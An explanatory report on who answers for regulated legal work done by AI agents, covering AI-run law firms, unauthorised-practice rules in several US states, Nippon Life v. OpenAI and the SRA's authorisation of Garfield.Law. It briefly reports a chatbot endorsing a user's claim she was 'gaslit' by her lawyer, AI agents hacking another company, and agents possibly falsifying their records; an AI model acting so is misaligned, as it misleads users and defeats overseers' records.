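# Professional accountability when AI systems deliver regulated professional services

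## How professions assign responsibility, and what AI-run firms change

In law, medicine, audit and engineering, some or all of the work is legally reserved for licence holders. The state, or a body acting with its authority, grants the licence. In return, the holder accepts duties towards clients and the public, submits to inspection, and can lose the licence for serious failures. Since about 2025, a growing number of firms, most visibly in law, have handed much of this reserved work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Regulators now have to decide who is responsible for work that no licence holder did.

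The state tests professionals' competence before licensing them because clients usually cannot judge the quality of the work, and because mistakes can do serious harm and many surface late. A patient cannot check a diagnosis, and a shareholder cannot redo an audit. A badly drafted will often comes to light only after the client has died and can no longer correct it. In most trades, a customer who gets poor work goes elsewhere next time, but that remedy works only if the customer can tell good work from bad and can recover from one bad choice.

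This protection also limits who may offer the service. Cornett and Bednarz (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, describe a growing consensus among American reformers that confining legal services to licensed lawyers and lawyer-owned firms has helped put legal help out of reach. They cite an index by the World Justice Project, a research organisation, that ranks the United States 107th of 142 countries for the accessibility and affordability of civil justice. They acknowledge that licensing is only one of several causes. The shortage of accessible, affordable legal help explains why cheap legal AI interests some regulators as well as investors.

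### Five parts, from licence to insurance

Suppose a bakery owner hires a law firm to draft an agreement buying out her business partner, and the final text omits a clause that would have freed her from the partner's debts. Five sets of rules apply to her case, in roughly the order she meets them: licensing, firm ownership, staff supervision, professional discipline, and compensation.

In the United States, each state licenses its own lawyers, usually under the authority of its supreme court, and lawyers answer to that court and its disciplinary office. Lawyers are licensed individually, and their firms generally don't need a licence. The American Bar Association, a voluntary national body, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct that the states adopt with their own changes. Rule 5.5 forbids lawyers to practise in breach of a state's licensing rules or to help anyone else do so. State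 law separately prohibits unauthorised practice, which means practising law without a licence. American doctors and engineers also hold personal licences from the states.

England and Wales also license individual solicitors, but the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorises firms as well, so a firm can itself break the rules and be held responsible. Fewer legal services require authorisation there than in American states, which tend to count legal advice and drafting for other people as the practice of law. In England and Wales, only a short list of reserved activities, such as conducting litigation, needs an authorised person or firm. Anyone may draft an ordinary commercial contract for a fee without a licence.

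Rule 5.4 forbids lawyers to share legal fees with non-lawyers or let them own or control a law firm, on the theory that a lawyer who depends on an investor may put the investor's return ahead of the client. The bakery's firm, if it is American, therefore almost certainly belongs to lawyers, who answer to the regulator for keeping outsiders from owning or controlling it. England and Wales and the state of Arizona license alternative business structures, which are law firms that non-lawyers may own or manage. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Native Firms, Built by Private Equity, Will Strain Legacy Model* (2026) describes the usual view that outside capital elsewhere bypasses law firms. Some of it goes to software vendors, and some to management services companies, which sell technology, staff and administration to a firm that professionals own.

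Inside the firm, a junior lawyer or a paralegal probably wrote the first draft of the agreement. Rule 5.1 requires partners and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to see that the firm's lawyers follow the professional rules, and Rule 5.3 imposes a matching duty to supervise assistants who are not lawyers. Under both rules, the senior lawyer answers to the regulator for making those efforts. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires managers to see that the firm has measures giving "reasonable assurance" about the assistant's conduct, and requires the direct supervisor to make reasonable efforts to supervise that assistant. What counts as reasonable depends on the case, according to State Bar of Arizona's *ER 5.1 Responsibilities of Lawyers Who Have Ownership Interests*, which suggests starting with policies that the firm trains its staff on, updates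 and enforces.

The American Bar Association's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022) makes a lawyer responsible for an assistant's misconduct only if the lawyer ordered or knowingly ratified it, or was a partner, manager or direct supervisor who learned of it in time to avoid or limit the harm and failed to act. A supervisor who trained a paralegal, checked the paralegal's draft sensibly and still didn't notice a missing clause has probably broken no rule.

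If the omission came from incompetence or neglect, the regulator can discipline the lawyer. Discipline ranges from a warning to suspension or removal from the register, and is meant more to protect future clients than to compensate this one. American regulators discipline individuals in nearly every case, while the SRA can also penalise a firm. Judges can separately punish a lawyer's conduct in a lawsuit with sanctions such as a fine or a costs order.

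The bakery owner needs the fifth part to get her money back. She claims for negligence against the lawyer, the firm or both. The firm is generally liable to her for an employee's mistake even if it supervised the employee well, so the law is stricter on this point than the disciplinary rules. Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans call malpractice insurance, pays successful claims up to the limit of the policy. The SRA requires the firms it authorises to carry it, while most American states let lawyers decide whether to.

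### AI-run firms in late 2026

An AI-run firm is one in which AI agents do most of the client work, regardless of who owns it or what licence it holds. The press and the firms themselves prefer the term "AI-native". The best known is Norm Law in New York, which the software company Norm Ai launched in November 2025 as a separate, affiliated firm. *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that Norm Ai had raised more than $260 million in under three years. *A fancy deck and a round of funding* (Huber) reported that the law firm had hired 40 attorneys. *The way that AI-native law firms handle legal tasks and processes* (Goodman) put the assets managed by Norm Ai's customers, mainly large financial institutions, at $30 trillion.

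In *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026), Norm Law's chair, Mike Schmidtberger, describes the firm's workflow. An email from a client's legal department goes straight to an AI agent, which does the assignment "in the first instance". A senior associate then reviews or improves the result and sends it to the client or to the other side of the deal, and a partner holds ultimate responsibility. Norm Law charges by the deal. Its lawyers also spend time "supervising, calibrating, and improving the AI agents", as the firm puts it in LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Norm Law Opens DC Office* (2026).

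Kyra Law, a British start-up, is much smaller. *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026) reports that it took its first clients in April 2026 and by late November had more than 150, mostly young companies, with over £1 million in annualised revenue. It employed three full-time solicitors and one part-time, and three more were about to join. Some forty clients per solicitor would not be unusual at an ordinary firm with routine work, but Kyra uses AI to do the drafting. AI also runs most of the administration, including engagement letters, identity checks and billing. For one client raising £1.5 million, other firms had quoted £30,000 and eight weeks; Kyra quoted £10,000 and promised to finish within the month. Joey Irwin, a solicitor and co-founder, says that nothing leaves the firm except through a qualified solicitor.

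The lawyers' work differs from firm to firm. QOSHE's *Why This AI Law Firm Is Ditching The Billable Hour* (2026) follows Ross Weiser, a lawyer at the contracts firm Crosby, who oversees many AI agents as they mark up contracts. He corrects legal nuances they missed, checks that they have not invented anything, and suggests changes to their prompts. At Covenant, which serves investors in private funds, software runs about 150 questions against each investment document, and Wooff reports that lawyers open the document and make a judgement call when the AI flags an issue. Goodman found that AI-native firms all use human lawyers to review and approve what the agents produce, but "review" covers both an associate who works through a whole draft and a lawyer who checks only what the software flags. The second lawyer is much more likely to miss an error that the software fails to flag.

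Almost all of these details come from the firms themselves, which have a commercial interest in how they are seen. Headcounts are fairly easy to verify, but the share of the work that agents do and their error rates are not. Forecasts deserve even more caution. Cox (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, quotes James Sutton, founder of the AI-native firm Carta Law, predicting that such firms could make up as much as 75% of the legal market within three years. Kent Zimmermann, a consultant to law firms, told Huber that these firms are more likely to hold a durable niche in routine, high-volume work, and he would first want to know whether their work has stood up in an adversarial or high-stakes setting.

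### Three arrangements

Who answers for AI's work depends heavily on how a business has arranged the humans around it, and three arrangements need keeping apart.

In one, a professional uses AI. Pierson Ferdinand, an American firm that opened in 2024 with 130 lawyers, employs no associates, and its partners use AI for the first drafts and summaries that juniors once wrote. Simon Leaf of Three Points Law, a British firm, told Wooff that the tools get a lawyer 65–75% of the way. Because a licence holder still does a good part of each job and knows the file, the old rules apply with little difficulty.

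In another arrangement, AI agents do most of the work in a licensed firm, such as Norm Law or Garfield.Law, the debt-recovery service that the SRA authorised in 2025. Complaints can still go to the firm or to a named professional, the licensed person whom the regulator holds answerable.

In the third arrangement, software answers the public directly, with no licence holder involved. A founder who asks a general chatbot to draft a shareholders' agreement has no lawyer, supervisor or professional indemnity policy behind the answer. Any remedy has to come from the provider's contract terms, from general consumer and liability law, or from a finding that the provider engaged in unauthorised practice. Irwin's sales pitch is aimed at these users, companies that would otherwise be "using Claude themselves".

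Kyra falls between the last two. Rose describes the firm as not currently regulated, which English law permits as long as it does not carry out reserved activities. Its solicitors still answer to the SRA for their own conduct, but the firm itself, which owns the agents, does not.

### Where the fit breaks down

Lawmakers and courts designed all five parts around human workers, who can be trained, supervised and punished. AI-run firms keep humans at the top but remove many from the middle, where most of the work happens.

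A licence certifies a person's competence. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that licensing regimes "have no vocabulary" for what a licence asserts when the substance of the work did not come from its holder. It adds that institutions long treated competent-looking work as a sign of competence, and that AI has made such work easy to produce while it remains hard to check. Ownership rules have a similar gap. Rule 5.4 keeps investors from directing the lawyers, but when a firm runs on an affiliate's platform, an investor-backed company writes and updates the agents that produce the first answer.

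Professional discipline depends on the worker having something to lose, so suspending an AI agent would be of no use. *An Economy of AI Agents*, a 2025 economics paper, asks whether an agent that has broken a contract, perhaps by accident, should be permanently blacklisted, and notes that without robust record-keeping, agents might erase or falsify their own records. It suggests a digital counterpart to occupational licensing, with specialised training for agents that work in fields such as law and finance. Compensation is less affected because a client can still sue the firm. But a court deciding negligence has to ask what a careful professional would have done, and professionals have no settled practice yet for checking agents.

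The existing rules' strongest answer to AI-run firms is supervision. Paralegals, like AI agents, have no lawyer's licence. The comment to Mississippi's rule, *Miss. R. Prof'l. Cond. 5.3*, says lawyers should take into account that these assistants lack legal training and "are not subject to professional discipline". It also makes the lawyer responsible for their work product. On this view, an AI agent is another assistant, and firms that promise a lawyer approves everything are applying the rule.

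An AI agent is comparable to a paralegal up to a point. A paralegal can lose a job, can be asked what happened, and produces drafts about as fast as a lawyer can read them. An agent works far faster, so a lawyer may skim its drafts and know less about them. This matters because the part of Rule 5.3 that makes a lawyer answer for an assistant's misconduct depends largely on what the lawyer knew. The general duty to make reasonable efforts still applies, but regulators would have to specify how much reading it requires. For British regulation more widely, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) raises the prospect of an "accountability loophole" around agents and suggests that the government may want a single legal framework for accountability, ownership and criminal liability across all sectors.

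AI-run firms have a financial incentive to check work less carefully. They are cheap because their lawyers spend fewer hours on each matter, and every hour of thorough checking reduces that saving.

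## Licensing: when an AI's advice is unauthorised practice

When a chatbot answers a member of the public with no law firm in between, licensing rules apply first. In most American states, the chatbot's provider breaks those rules if the answer amounts to practising law, however good the answer is. In England and Wales, giving the same answer is usually lawful. American courts have barely begun to decide when an AI's advice counts as practising law, and several states are writing their own rules in the meantime.

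### Applying the law to another person's facts

Utah's Rule 4-802 defines practising law as representing another person's interests by informing, advising or assisting that person, or by drafting documents, through applying the law to that person's "facts and circumstances". A "person" can be a company. Only licensed members of the bar may practise law, apart from a list of exceptions. The Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), the papers of a group advising the court on AI and legal technology, includes this definition with proposed changes.

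Suppose the bakery owner skips the law firm and asks a chatbot what a release of debts is. The rule lets anyone give general legal information like this. Then she pastes in the bakery's loan agreement and asks whether the buyout will free her from her partner's debts. The chatbot replies that it will not, and drafts a clause to fix the problem. It has now applied the law to her facts and produced a document for her. Although the chatbot is not a person, the company that runs it is. The company's best argument is that it represents nobody's interests and only supplies a tool she uses to represent herself, which the rule allows. The working group was not persuaded. It considers that using ChatGPT for advice on one's own disputes and for drafting court papers would probably count as unauthorised practice.

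A form-filling service may or may not count as legal practice, depending on what it does. Anyone in Utah may sell blank legal forms, and anyone may give clerical help with a court's own form if the help is free. But under the notes to the state's rule, "selecting, drafting, or completing" documents that affect another person's rights is legal practice. A website that asks a tenant ten questions, picks the right form and fills it in for a fee is therefore doing work reserved for licence holders. Utah also issues a limited licence to paralegals who advise people on which form to use in divorces, evictions and small debt cases, which they would not need if anyone could choose forms for others.

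Tax software fits the definition more clearly than either. It takes the user's income and expenses, applies the tax code to them and generates a return. Utah exempts accountants and tax preparers, and a software company might claim to be a tax preparer. Although no one proposes to shut tax software down, the working group notes that it would meet the definition in some other states because no exempt person is involved.

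England and Wales regulate legal work by task. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities: appearing in court for someone, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents that transfer property, probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone may do other legal work, including advising on how the law applies to a particular dispute. The bakery owner's chatbot could therefore lawfully advise her and draft her clause. The form-filler would need authorisation to prepare a transfer of land, but the tax software would not need authorisation. The law also protects the title of solicitor by making it an offence to pretend to be one.

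The Utah Supreme Court working group considered regulating by activity, an option that the National Center for State Courts, which supports American state courts, had put forward in 2025. It rejected the option on the ground that the technology was changing too quickly for anyone to sort its uses into regulated and unregulated kinds. This objection is weaker against the English list, which names a few tasks that Parliament thinks dangerous in unlicensed hands rather than sorting software, because those tasks stay the same whoever or whatever performs them.

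### Rare enforcement and who complains

Unauthorised practice is a misdemeanour in Utah, where it can also bring civil penalties and lawsuits from people it harms. But studies from the past decade found little enforcement anywhere in the United States, according to the working group. Regulators may be saving their effort for cases in which somebody was hurt. Legal scholars cited by the group instead suggest that many complaints are meant to protect lawyers' market, since lawyers report unlicensed providers more often than consumers do. The pattern is some evidence of that motive but doesn't prove it, because clients often cannot tell that advice was bad, and a lawyer may be the first to notice.

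Even so, a rule that is rarely enforced can still deter. The working group heard from three outside experts in May 2026, who all thought that uncertainty about the rule was discouraging useful tools. Legal aid organisations with small budgets are especially wary of the risk. Better-funded companies try to get round the rule with disclaimers. SixFifty, a legal software company, tells users that its service is not legal advice, that the AI can make mistakes, and that using it does not create attorney–client privilege, which lets clients keep their communications with a lawyer from an opponent. Critics object that such disclaimers make no difference when the tool applies law to a user's facts or generates a legal document. The critics are right under Utah's present wording, because the definition depends on what the provider does, even if the provider denies doing it.

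Meanwhile, people are already using AI for legal work. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that found text flagged as AI-written in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

### Texas, Colorado, Utah and New York

Texas has the simplest exemption. Section 81.101(c) of its Government Code excludes books, forms, "computer software, or similar products" from the definition of legal practice if they state clearly and conspicuously that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The provider needs no lawyer, quality checks or permission. The Texas legislature passed the statute in 1999, though Utah's draft calls it recent. Earlier that year a federal judge had barred Texas sales of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped users complete wills, leases and other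 forms, after ruling that its publisher was practising law without a licence. An appeals court lifted the ban after the statute passed, and the exemption remains in force. Its drafters had packaged software in mind, and a court would have to decide whether a chatbot that holds a long conversation about one user's case is a "similar product" or something closer to a service. Lucian Pera, a Tennessee lawyer and specialist in legal ethics, told the Utah group that his own proposal and a New York City Bar draft are both modelled on the Texas statute.

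Colorado changed its enforcement without changing its definition of unauthorised practice. In September 2025 the state's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which investigates unauthorised practice, announced that it would generally not act against certain non-lawyer providers, chiefly technology platforms. IAALS's *Colorado's New Non-Prosecution Policy Seeks to Balance Innovation, Access, and Consumer Safety* sets out the policy's conditions. IAALS is a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, and one of its staff, Jessica Bednarz, served on the Colorado working group, so its account is sympathetic.

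The provider must have either lawyer supervision or some quality-assurance oversight. Only this condition bears directly on whether the advice is right, and the "or" appears to let a company meet it without a lawyer. The provider must also disclose clearly that it is not a licensed lawyer and be open about its privacy and confidentiality practices. Users must acknowledge the service's nature and limits. There must be no evidence of misconduct, which covers misleading statements about the service and harm to its customers. A provider that harms customers therefore loses its protection, whereas a Texas provider keeps its exemption as long as it displays the disclaimer. The policy doesn't extend to matters involving incarceration, or to juvenile detention, safety or custody decisions.

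Utah's draft describes the Colorado policy as a safe harbour. The Colorado office rejects the term because, it says, the policy records internal practice and lacks the force of law. The office could change its mind, and the policy does not bind private plaintiffs. IAALS accepts that a permanent rule would give developers more certainty. But it points out that rule changes can take years and often meet strong opposition, while a regulator can adopt such a policy under its existing authority and collect evidence as the policy operates. The Colorado policy is a three-year pilot that should run until about September 2028, and an evaluation is planned. In 2026 IAALS and Duke University's Center on Law & Technology published a toolkit for regulators in other states who want to copy the policy.

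Utah's working group prefers a rule. Its draft of 26 August 2026 would add a new exception to Rule 4-802 for legal services provided "through technology-based tools", including AI, as long as the user sees three conspicuous notices:

- The tool is not an attorney and does not provide the same advice or service that a human lawyer could.
- Using it creates no attorney–client privilege, so what the user types is not confidential, could reach other parties and could be used in litigation.
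- The tool can make mistakes and does not replace advice from a licensed lawyer.

Utah's draft exception covers services as well as products, so it fits a chatbot better than the Texas wording does. The group chose a rule over a court order because a rule goes through public comment and gives developers more certainty. It had little local experience to guide it, since the state's regulatory sandbox had not launched any service with minimal lawyer involvement. A note in the draft leaves open whether Utah should require a human lawyer's involvement, as the group understands Colorado to do, or follow Texas and require none. The draft went to the group's meeting on 2 September 2026. Before it can take effect, enforcement staff at the state bar must vet it, the public must comment on it, and the court must adopt it.

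New York's legislature has been considering a bill that takes the opposite approach. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in April 2025, and an amendment has since changed it considerably. Law Commentary's *New York Senate Bill Would Bar AI Chatbots* quotes her complaint that no law stops a language model from telling users that it is a lawyer or a licensed therapist and then advising them accordingly. Her original text went much further, barring chatbots from giving substantive advice that only a licence holder may give. The law firm Perkins Coie warned in *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* that the bill would do more to raise companies' litigation and compliance costs than to curb unlicensed advice. The New York State Bar Association's AI committee supported the bill in a March 2026 memo, *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545*. Bloomberg Government's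 *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws*, published the same month, objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and unauthorised practice began. Sateesh Nori, who works in legal services in New York, told the Utah group that the bill might force his organisation to close two tools it had built, one for tenants with poor housing conditions and one for recovering security deposits.

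The New York State Senate amended *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) on 26 May 2026. The bill would now forbid operators from knowingly letting their chatbots impersonate a real or fictitious licensed professional in a way that would be illegal for a human. On its natural reading, it would allow a chatbot to draft a motion if it didn't pose as a lawyer, although Utah's draft, written three months later, still describes the bill as a ban on legal advice from chatbots. The attorney general would enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and the amended text gives users no right to sue. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not protect an operator from liability, but the operator would have a defence if a user had deliberately bypassed its safeguards. The professions covered include law, medicine and engineering but not accountancy.

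According to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *NY S07263* (2025), the New York Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, four days after the Assembly's version moved to a third reading. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it by the end of the 2025–2026 session. The law firm Dechert reported in spring 2026 that a similar bill was pending in New Hampshire and that a Virginia committee had tabled another.

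### Nippon Life and DoNotPay

The case most likely to test the old statutes against a chatbot began in Illinois on 4 March 2026. According to the complaint by the insurer Nippon Life (2026), Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against it in January 2024 and gave up all further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he told her the settlement ruled that out. She uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". Nippon says the chatbot agreed that she had, and that she dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen, which the court refused. She then added Nippon to a second lawsuit. Nippon counts more than 60 filings across the two cases, including one with a fabricated citation.

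Nippon claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, aided her abuse of the court process, and practised law without a licence. Nippon asks for $300,000 to cover its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order permanently barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The claim about the settlement requires proof that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intended the breach, and Nippon argues that OpenAI learned of it when Dela Torre described it to the chatbot. The licensing statute contains no such requirement in the words Nippon relies on. It forbids any "person" to practise law without a licence, so the dispute over that claim is about who, if anyone, practised.

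OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports its central argument, that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply. OpenAI also says that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use a tool to do so, and that users agree not to treat the chatbot's output as a substitute for professional advice. In the same filing, it praises ChatGPT as an aid to access to justice. Kalish objects that OpenAI presents its product as good enough to help people in court but too mechanical to give advice. These positions are not strictly inconsistent, since a legal textbook also helps people in court without practising law. But a textbook doesn't read a client's letters and draft her motion, and the American definitions of legal practice depend on that step.

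Nippon replied that OpenAI is the defendant, that it answers for its tool, and that it showed its intent through the way it trained the model. Nippon also pointed to OpenAI's report on an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company. In that report, OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" and described them as acting on what they knew. That language is relevant, if at all, to the claims that require intent. On licensing, Kalish compares ChatGPT with an unlicensed friend. A friend who had done the same work for Dela Torre would clearly have broken the law, because the exemption for people who represent themselves doesn't extend to their helpers.

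Nippon may have made the licensing claim harder than it needed to be by suing under Illinois's Attorney Act rather than the state's 1917 ban on corporations providing legal services. The 1917 law is the obvious fit for a company that runs a chatbot, since it would largely avoid the argument over whether ChatGPT is a person. Kalish explains that the two statutes have different origins. The Attorney Act dates from the mid-1800s, when many states let almost anyone practise law. New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. Its act targeted unlicensed people who stood in for litigants, and in *Robb v. Smith* (1841) the state's supreme court relied on it to reject a brief that an unlicensed agent had signed. The 1917 ban came after corporations began to compete with lawyers.

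*Designed to Cross*, a commentary published on Stanford Law School's website, argues that the case is really about product liability and that the failure lay in the product's design. On that view, a court could hold OpenAI responsible without deciding what counts as practising law. The case was still pending in October 2026.

Earlier suits against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", did little to settle the law. MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, sued it in 2023, but a federal judge dismissed the case because the firm had shown no concrete injury and so lacked standing. Jonathan Faridian, a customer, brought a separate action in California over documents he considered substandard. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, got further without relying on licensing law. It accused DoNotPay of claiming, without testing, that its service matched a human lawyer.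 In early 2025 it finalised an order requiring the company to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

### Whether chats with an AI are privileged

Utah's draft would require providers to tell users that their chats are not confidential and could be used against them. Courts are split on whether that is true. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a criminal case, a federal judge in New York held that attorney–client privilege did not protect the defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude because Claude is not an attorney.

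The contrary rulings rest on a different protection, work product, which covers material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a federal court in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff hand over her ChatGPT material, reasoning that ChatGPT is a tool and the chats therefore recorded her own thinking about her case. A New York court reached a similar result in *Assini v. Hayward* (2026), and added that a company's collection of user data doesn't remove every expectation of privacy. In *Shealy v. Seaside Investments* (June 2026), a Massachusetts court also treated AI as a tool but reached the opposite result, because the output revealed nothing about the thinking of a lawyer or other representative.

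The courts are therefore less divided than the results suggest. None of the rulings treats a chatbot as a lawyer, and the open question is whether a person who prepares a case with software keeps the protection that handwritten notes would have. The Utah Supreme Court group accepts that no dominant rule has emerged, yet its proposed notice states flatly that the information "is not confidential". That is a prudent warning, but it states the law more broadly than *Warner* and *Assini* allow, and a user who believes it may not think to claim a protection she has.

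### What disclaimers protect and what they leave out

The case for the Texas and Utah approach is that people already get legal advice from chatbots, and the existing ban does little to protect them. It mainly keeps careful providers, such as legal aid groups, out of a market that less careful ones have already entered. A clear exemption would let the careful providers in. Many of their users would otherwise have no help, so their services should often be compared with having no lawyer. The notices might also correct some users' belief that they are talking to the equivalent of a solicitor.

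However, a notice is no substitute for a licence. Reading that the tool can make mistakes doesn't help a client spot one in her own agreement, and she may not have read the notice at all. Minutes published by Utah Courts record that the group discussed whether clicking through a disclaimer amounts to a knowing and voluntary waiver. If the advice turns out to be wrong, no licence holder is accountable for it and no regulator can suspend anyone.

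The standard reply is that civil remedies remain, and Utah's draft states that its exception leaves them untouched, but the exception would presumably remove one. Utah's statute lets people harmed by unauthorised practice sue, and a provider that shows the three notices would no longer be engaged in unauthorised practice. Users would have to rely on negligence, product liability or consumer protection law. Many AI companies' terms also contain broad waivers of liability. Pera suspects that some of these breach state consumer law, which would help users, but they might have to go to court to find out. The working group itself doubts that people who represent themselves could afford such a case. They would need a lawyer to sue the provider, and many of them turned to a chatbot because they could not pay for one.

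Public enforcement could fill part of the gap, as the Federal Trade Commission's action against DoNotPay shows. But the commission pursued DoNotPay for what it had promised, and a provider that displays Utah's notices has promised very little. Colorado's conditions constrain providers more, because its regulator can withdraw protection once there is evidence of harm, although someone still has to report the harm. Nippon, which says Dela Torre's filings cost it about $300,000, could afford to sue over ChatGPT's advice, but it was her opponent in the case, not the person who had relied on the advice.

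## Authorising an AI-run law firm in England and Wales

England and Wales regulate legal AI mainly by authorising firms, and since 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has authorised two firms whose software does most of the client work. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), an article for the International Bar Association, reports that no other jurisdiction had done the same by April 2026. At these firms, a solicitor answers to a regulator for the work, and the firm must carry insurance. Graciela Dela Torre had neither protection when she relied on ChatGPT.

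### What the SRA checks

The SRA has no special licence for AI-run firms. Any applicant must show that its owners and managers are fit to run a law firm and that it has systems for complying with the SRA's rules. It needs a lawyer with at least three years' experience to supervise its work. It must also fill two compliance posts with people the SRA approves, though one person may hold both. The compliance officer for legal practice must take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm follows the rules, and must report serious breaches. The compliance officer for finance is responsible for the firm's finances, including clients' money. If the firm is a limited company, its professional indemnity insurance must cover at least £3 million for each claim.

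Garfield.Law, which recovers debts of up to £10,000, took eight months to complete this process. Its founders are Philip Young, who spent 25 years as a litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist turned software developer. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* shows that the firm became an alternative business structure on 14 March 2025 and that Young holds both compliance posts. The firm presumably took this form because Long is not a lawyer. The SRA announced the decision in May.

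Young described the process on the podcast The Geek in Review, in the episode *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (2025). The SRA began by asking whether it had the power to regulate the service. Young had concluded that Garfield would be conducting litigation, and the SRA agreed, although Parliament had left the limits of that term unclear. It then questioned him about the founders, the product, and how a solicitor's duties to clients and the court would apply.

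In its announcement, the SRA said it had sought reassurance that Garfield could check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It also described three safeguards: the system cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to fabricating citations; it takes a step only after the client has approved it; and the firm would monitor claims more closely during the launch phase. The ban on case law restricts Garfield little, since small debt claims mostly depend on facts and procedure, but it would seriously restrict a firm that argued appeals.

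The Law Gazette reported that the limits on case law and autonomy were conditions of approval. However, the licence terms on the SRA's public register are general and mention neither AI nor case law, and the licence covers probate and property documents as well as litigation. The safeguards therefore seem to depend on what Garfield agreed with the SRA and on continued monitoring. If so, Garfield could loosen them without a public change to its licence.

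Young says the SRA told him that a system at least as good as a reasonably competent human would be good enough. That standard is close to the test courts apply in negligence claims, and it does not require software to be perfect, which no solicitor is. But neither Garfield nor the SRA appears to have published any measurement of whether the system meets it.

The firm meets the SRA every quarter. Because the software records each step a user takes, Long can give the regulator reports on how clients move through a claim, which an ordinary firm would struggle to compile from its files. The SRA also wants to watch all firms more closely, and its proposed strategy for 2027–30 would supervise risks across firms and the market as well as individuals (Rose, 2026, *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"*). This suits AI-run firms, where one software fault can affect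 every client at once.

It may become harder for a firm to name one person for everything. The SRA has proposed that a sole practitioner should not hold a compliance role once the firm's turnover passes £600,000. A sole practitioner criticised the threshold as "a ceiling on growth" in Legal Futures' *Regulate sole practices on evidence, not turnover* (2026). Garfield is a company with two founders, so the proposal may not apply to it. But relying on one person is riskier with AI, because software lets a firm with one solicitor take on a lot of work before it has to hire another.

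### One debt, from invoice to hearing

Suppose a café company owes a bakery owner £4,000 for bread. She signs up to Garfield, passes the identity checks that every law firm must make, and uploads her unpaid invoice and the supply contract. A language model extracts who owes the money, how much, and since when.

Ordinary program code then tests whether Garfield can take the claim. It rejects debts above £10,000, debts too old to sue over, and debts under contracts that send disputes to arbitration. Garfield also looks up the café at Companies House, the public register of companies, and tells her whether it appears solvent. Finally, it shows her its interpretation of the claim so that she can correct it.

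Young and Long described the design as a hybrid in another podcast, the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*. A rule-based "expert system", which Long describes as a codified version of Young's brain, determines what stage a claim has reached and which steps are possible next. Several language models work in parallel within those limits to read documents, interpret the client's instructions and change parts of the claim to match, but none of them determines whether the claim is valid.

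This arrangement keeps a language model from inventing a procedure or pursuing a claim that the rules exclude, but it can't guarantee that the facts are right. If the model misreads the date on the bakery's invoice, the code will apply the correct time limit to the wrong date. The client's check is therefore essential, and it works well for facts she knows, such as dates and sums. She is much less able to check the legal wording of a court document.

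Once she has confirmed the facts, Garfield can draft a polite reminder to the café for £2, or a formal letter before action for £7.50, plus VAT. The letter must state the amount owed, what it is for, when it was due and the interest. If the café still doesn't pay, Garfield calculates the interest and drafts a claim form and a statement of the facts behind the claim. After she approves the documents, Garfield sends them to the court through a direct data link.

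If the café ignores the claim, Garfield applies for a default judgment. If it admits the debt but asks for time, Garfield helps the claimant decide whether to accept. Young estimates that only 2–5% of such cases are defended. In defended cases, Garfield drafts her response, takes her through compulsory telephone mediation and the exchange of documents, and then prepares the court bundle and a short written argument. It also gives her a note on practical matters such as what to wear and how to address the judge. Garfield does not speak at the hearing, which usually lasts an hour, so she presents the case herself or hires a barrister.

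It is less clear how much of the work a lawyer checks. At launch, Young personally checked every output, and he said that this could not last if the business grew. He plans to move to checking samples and to concentrate on the riskiest work, mainly defended claims, and he says the SRA shares this plan. In April 2026 he told Thomas that a lawyer checks documents created by language models before they go out. Taken literally, this leaves out the documents that Garfield produces from templates, although Young may have been describing the same practice in different words. He added that the lawyer rarely has to change anything, and that human checking may soon be more of a risk than a benefit.

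Long says the team spends more time testing Garfield than building it, and that one method is to have a language model pose as a customer, sometimes one with no valid debt, to see whether Garfield classifies the case correctly. The firm can run many scenarios quickly this way, but a simulated customer may not make the mistakes a real one would.

### Garfield's record so far

Garfield and the SRA had agreed on a quiet six-month rollout, but press coverage forced a public launch, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*. Law firms made up about two-fifths of its early users, and most of those were chasing their own unpaid bills. Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares "£7k in 5 minutes" debt recovery* reported that in September 2025 a transport consultancy said it had recovered about £7,000 without going to court, using a letter that cost £7.50. Garfield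 says that the Mazur ruling that month, on who may conduct litigation, pushed more law firms towards AI.

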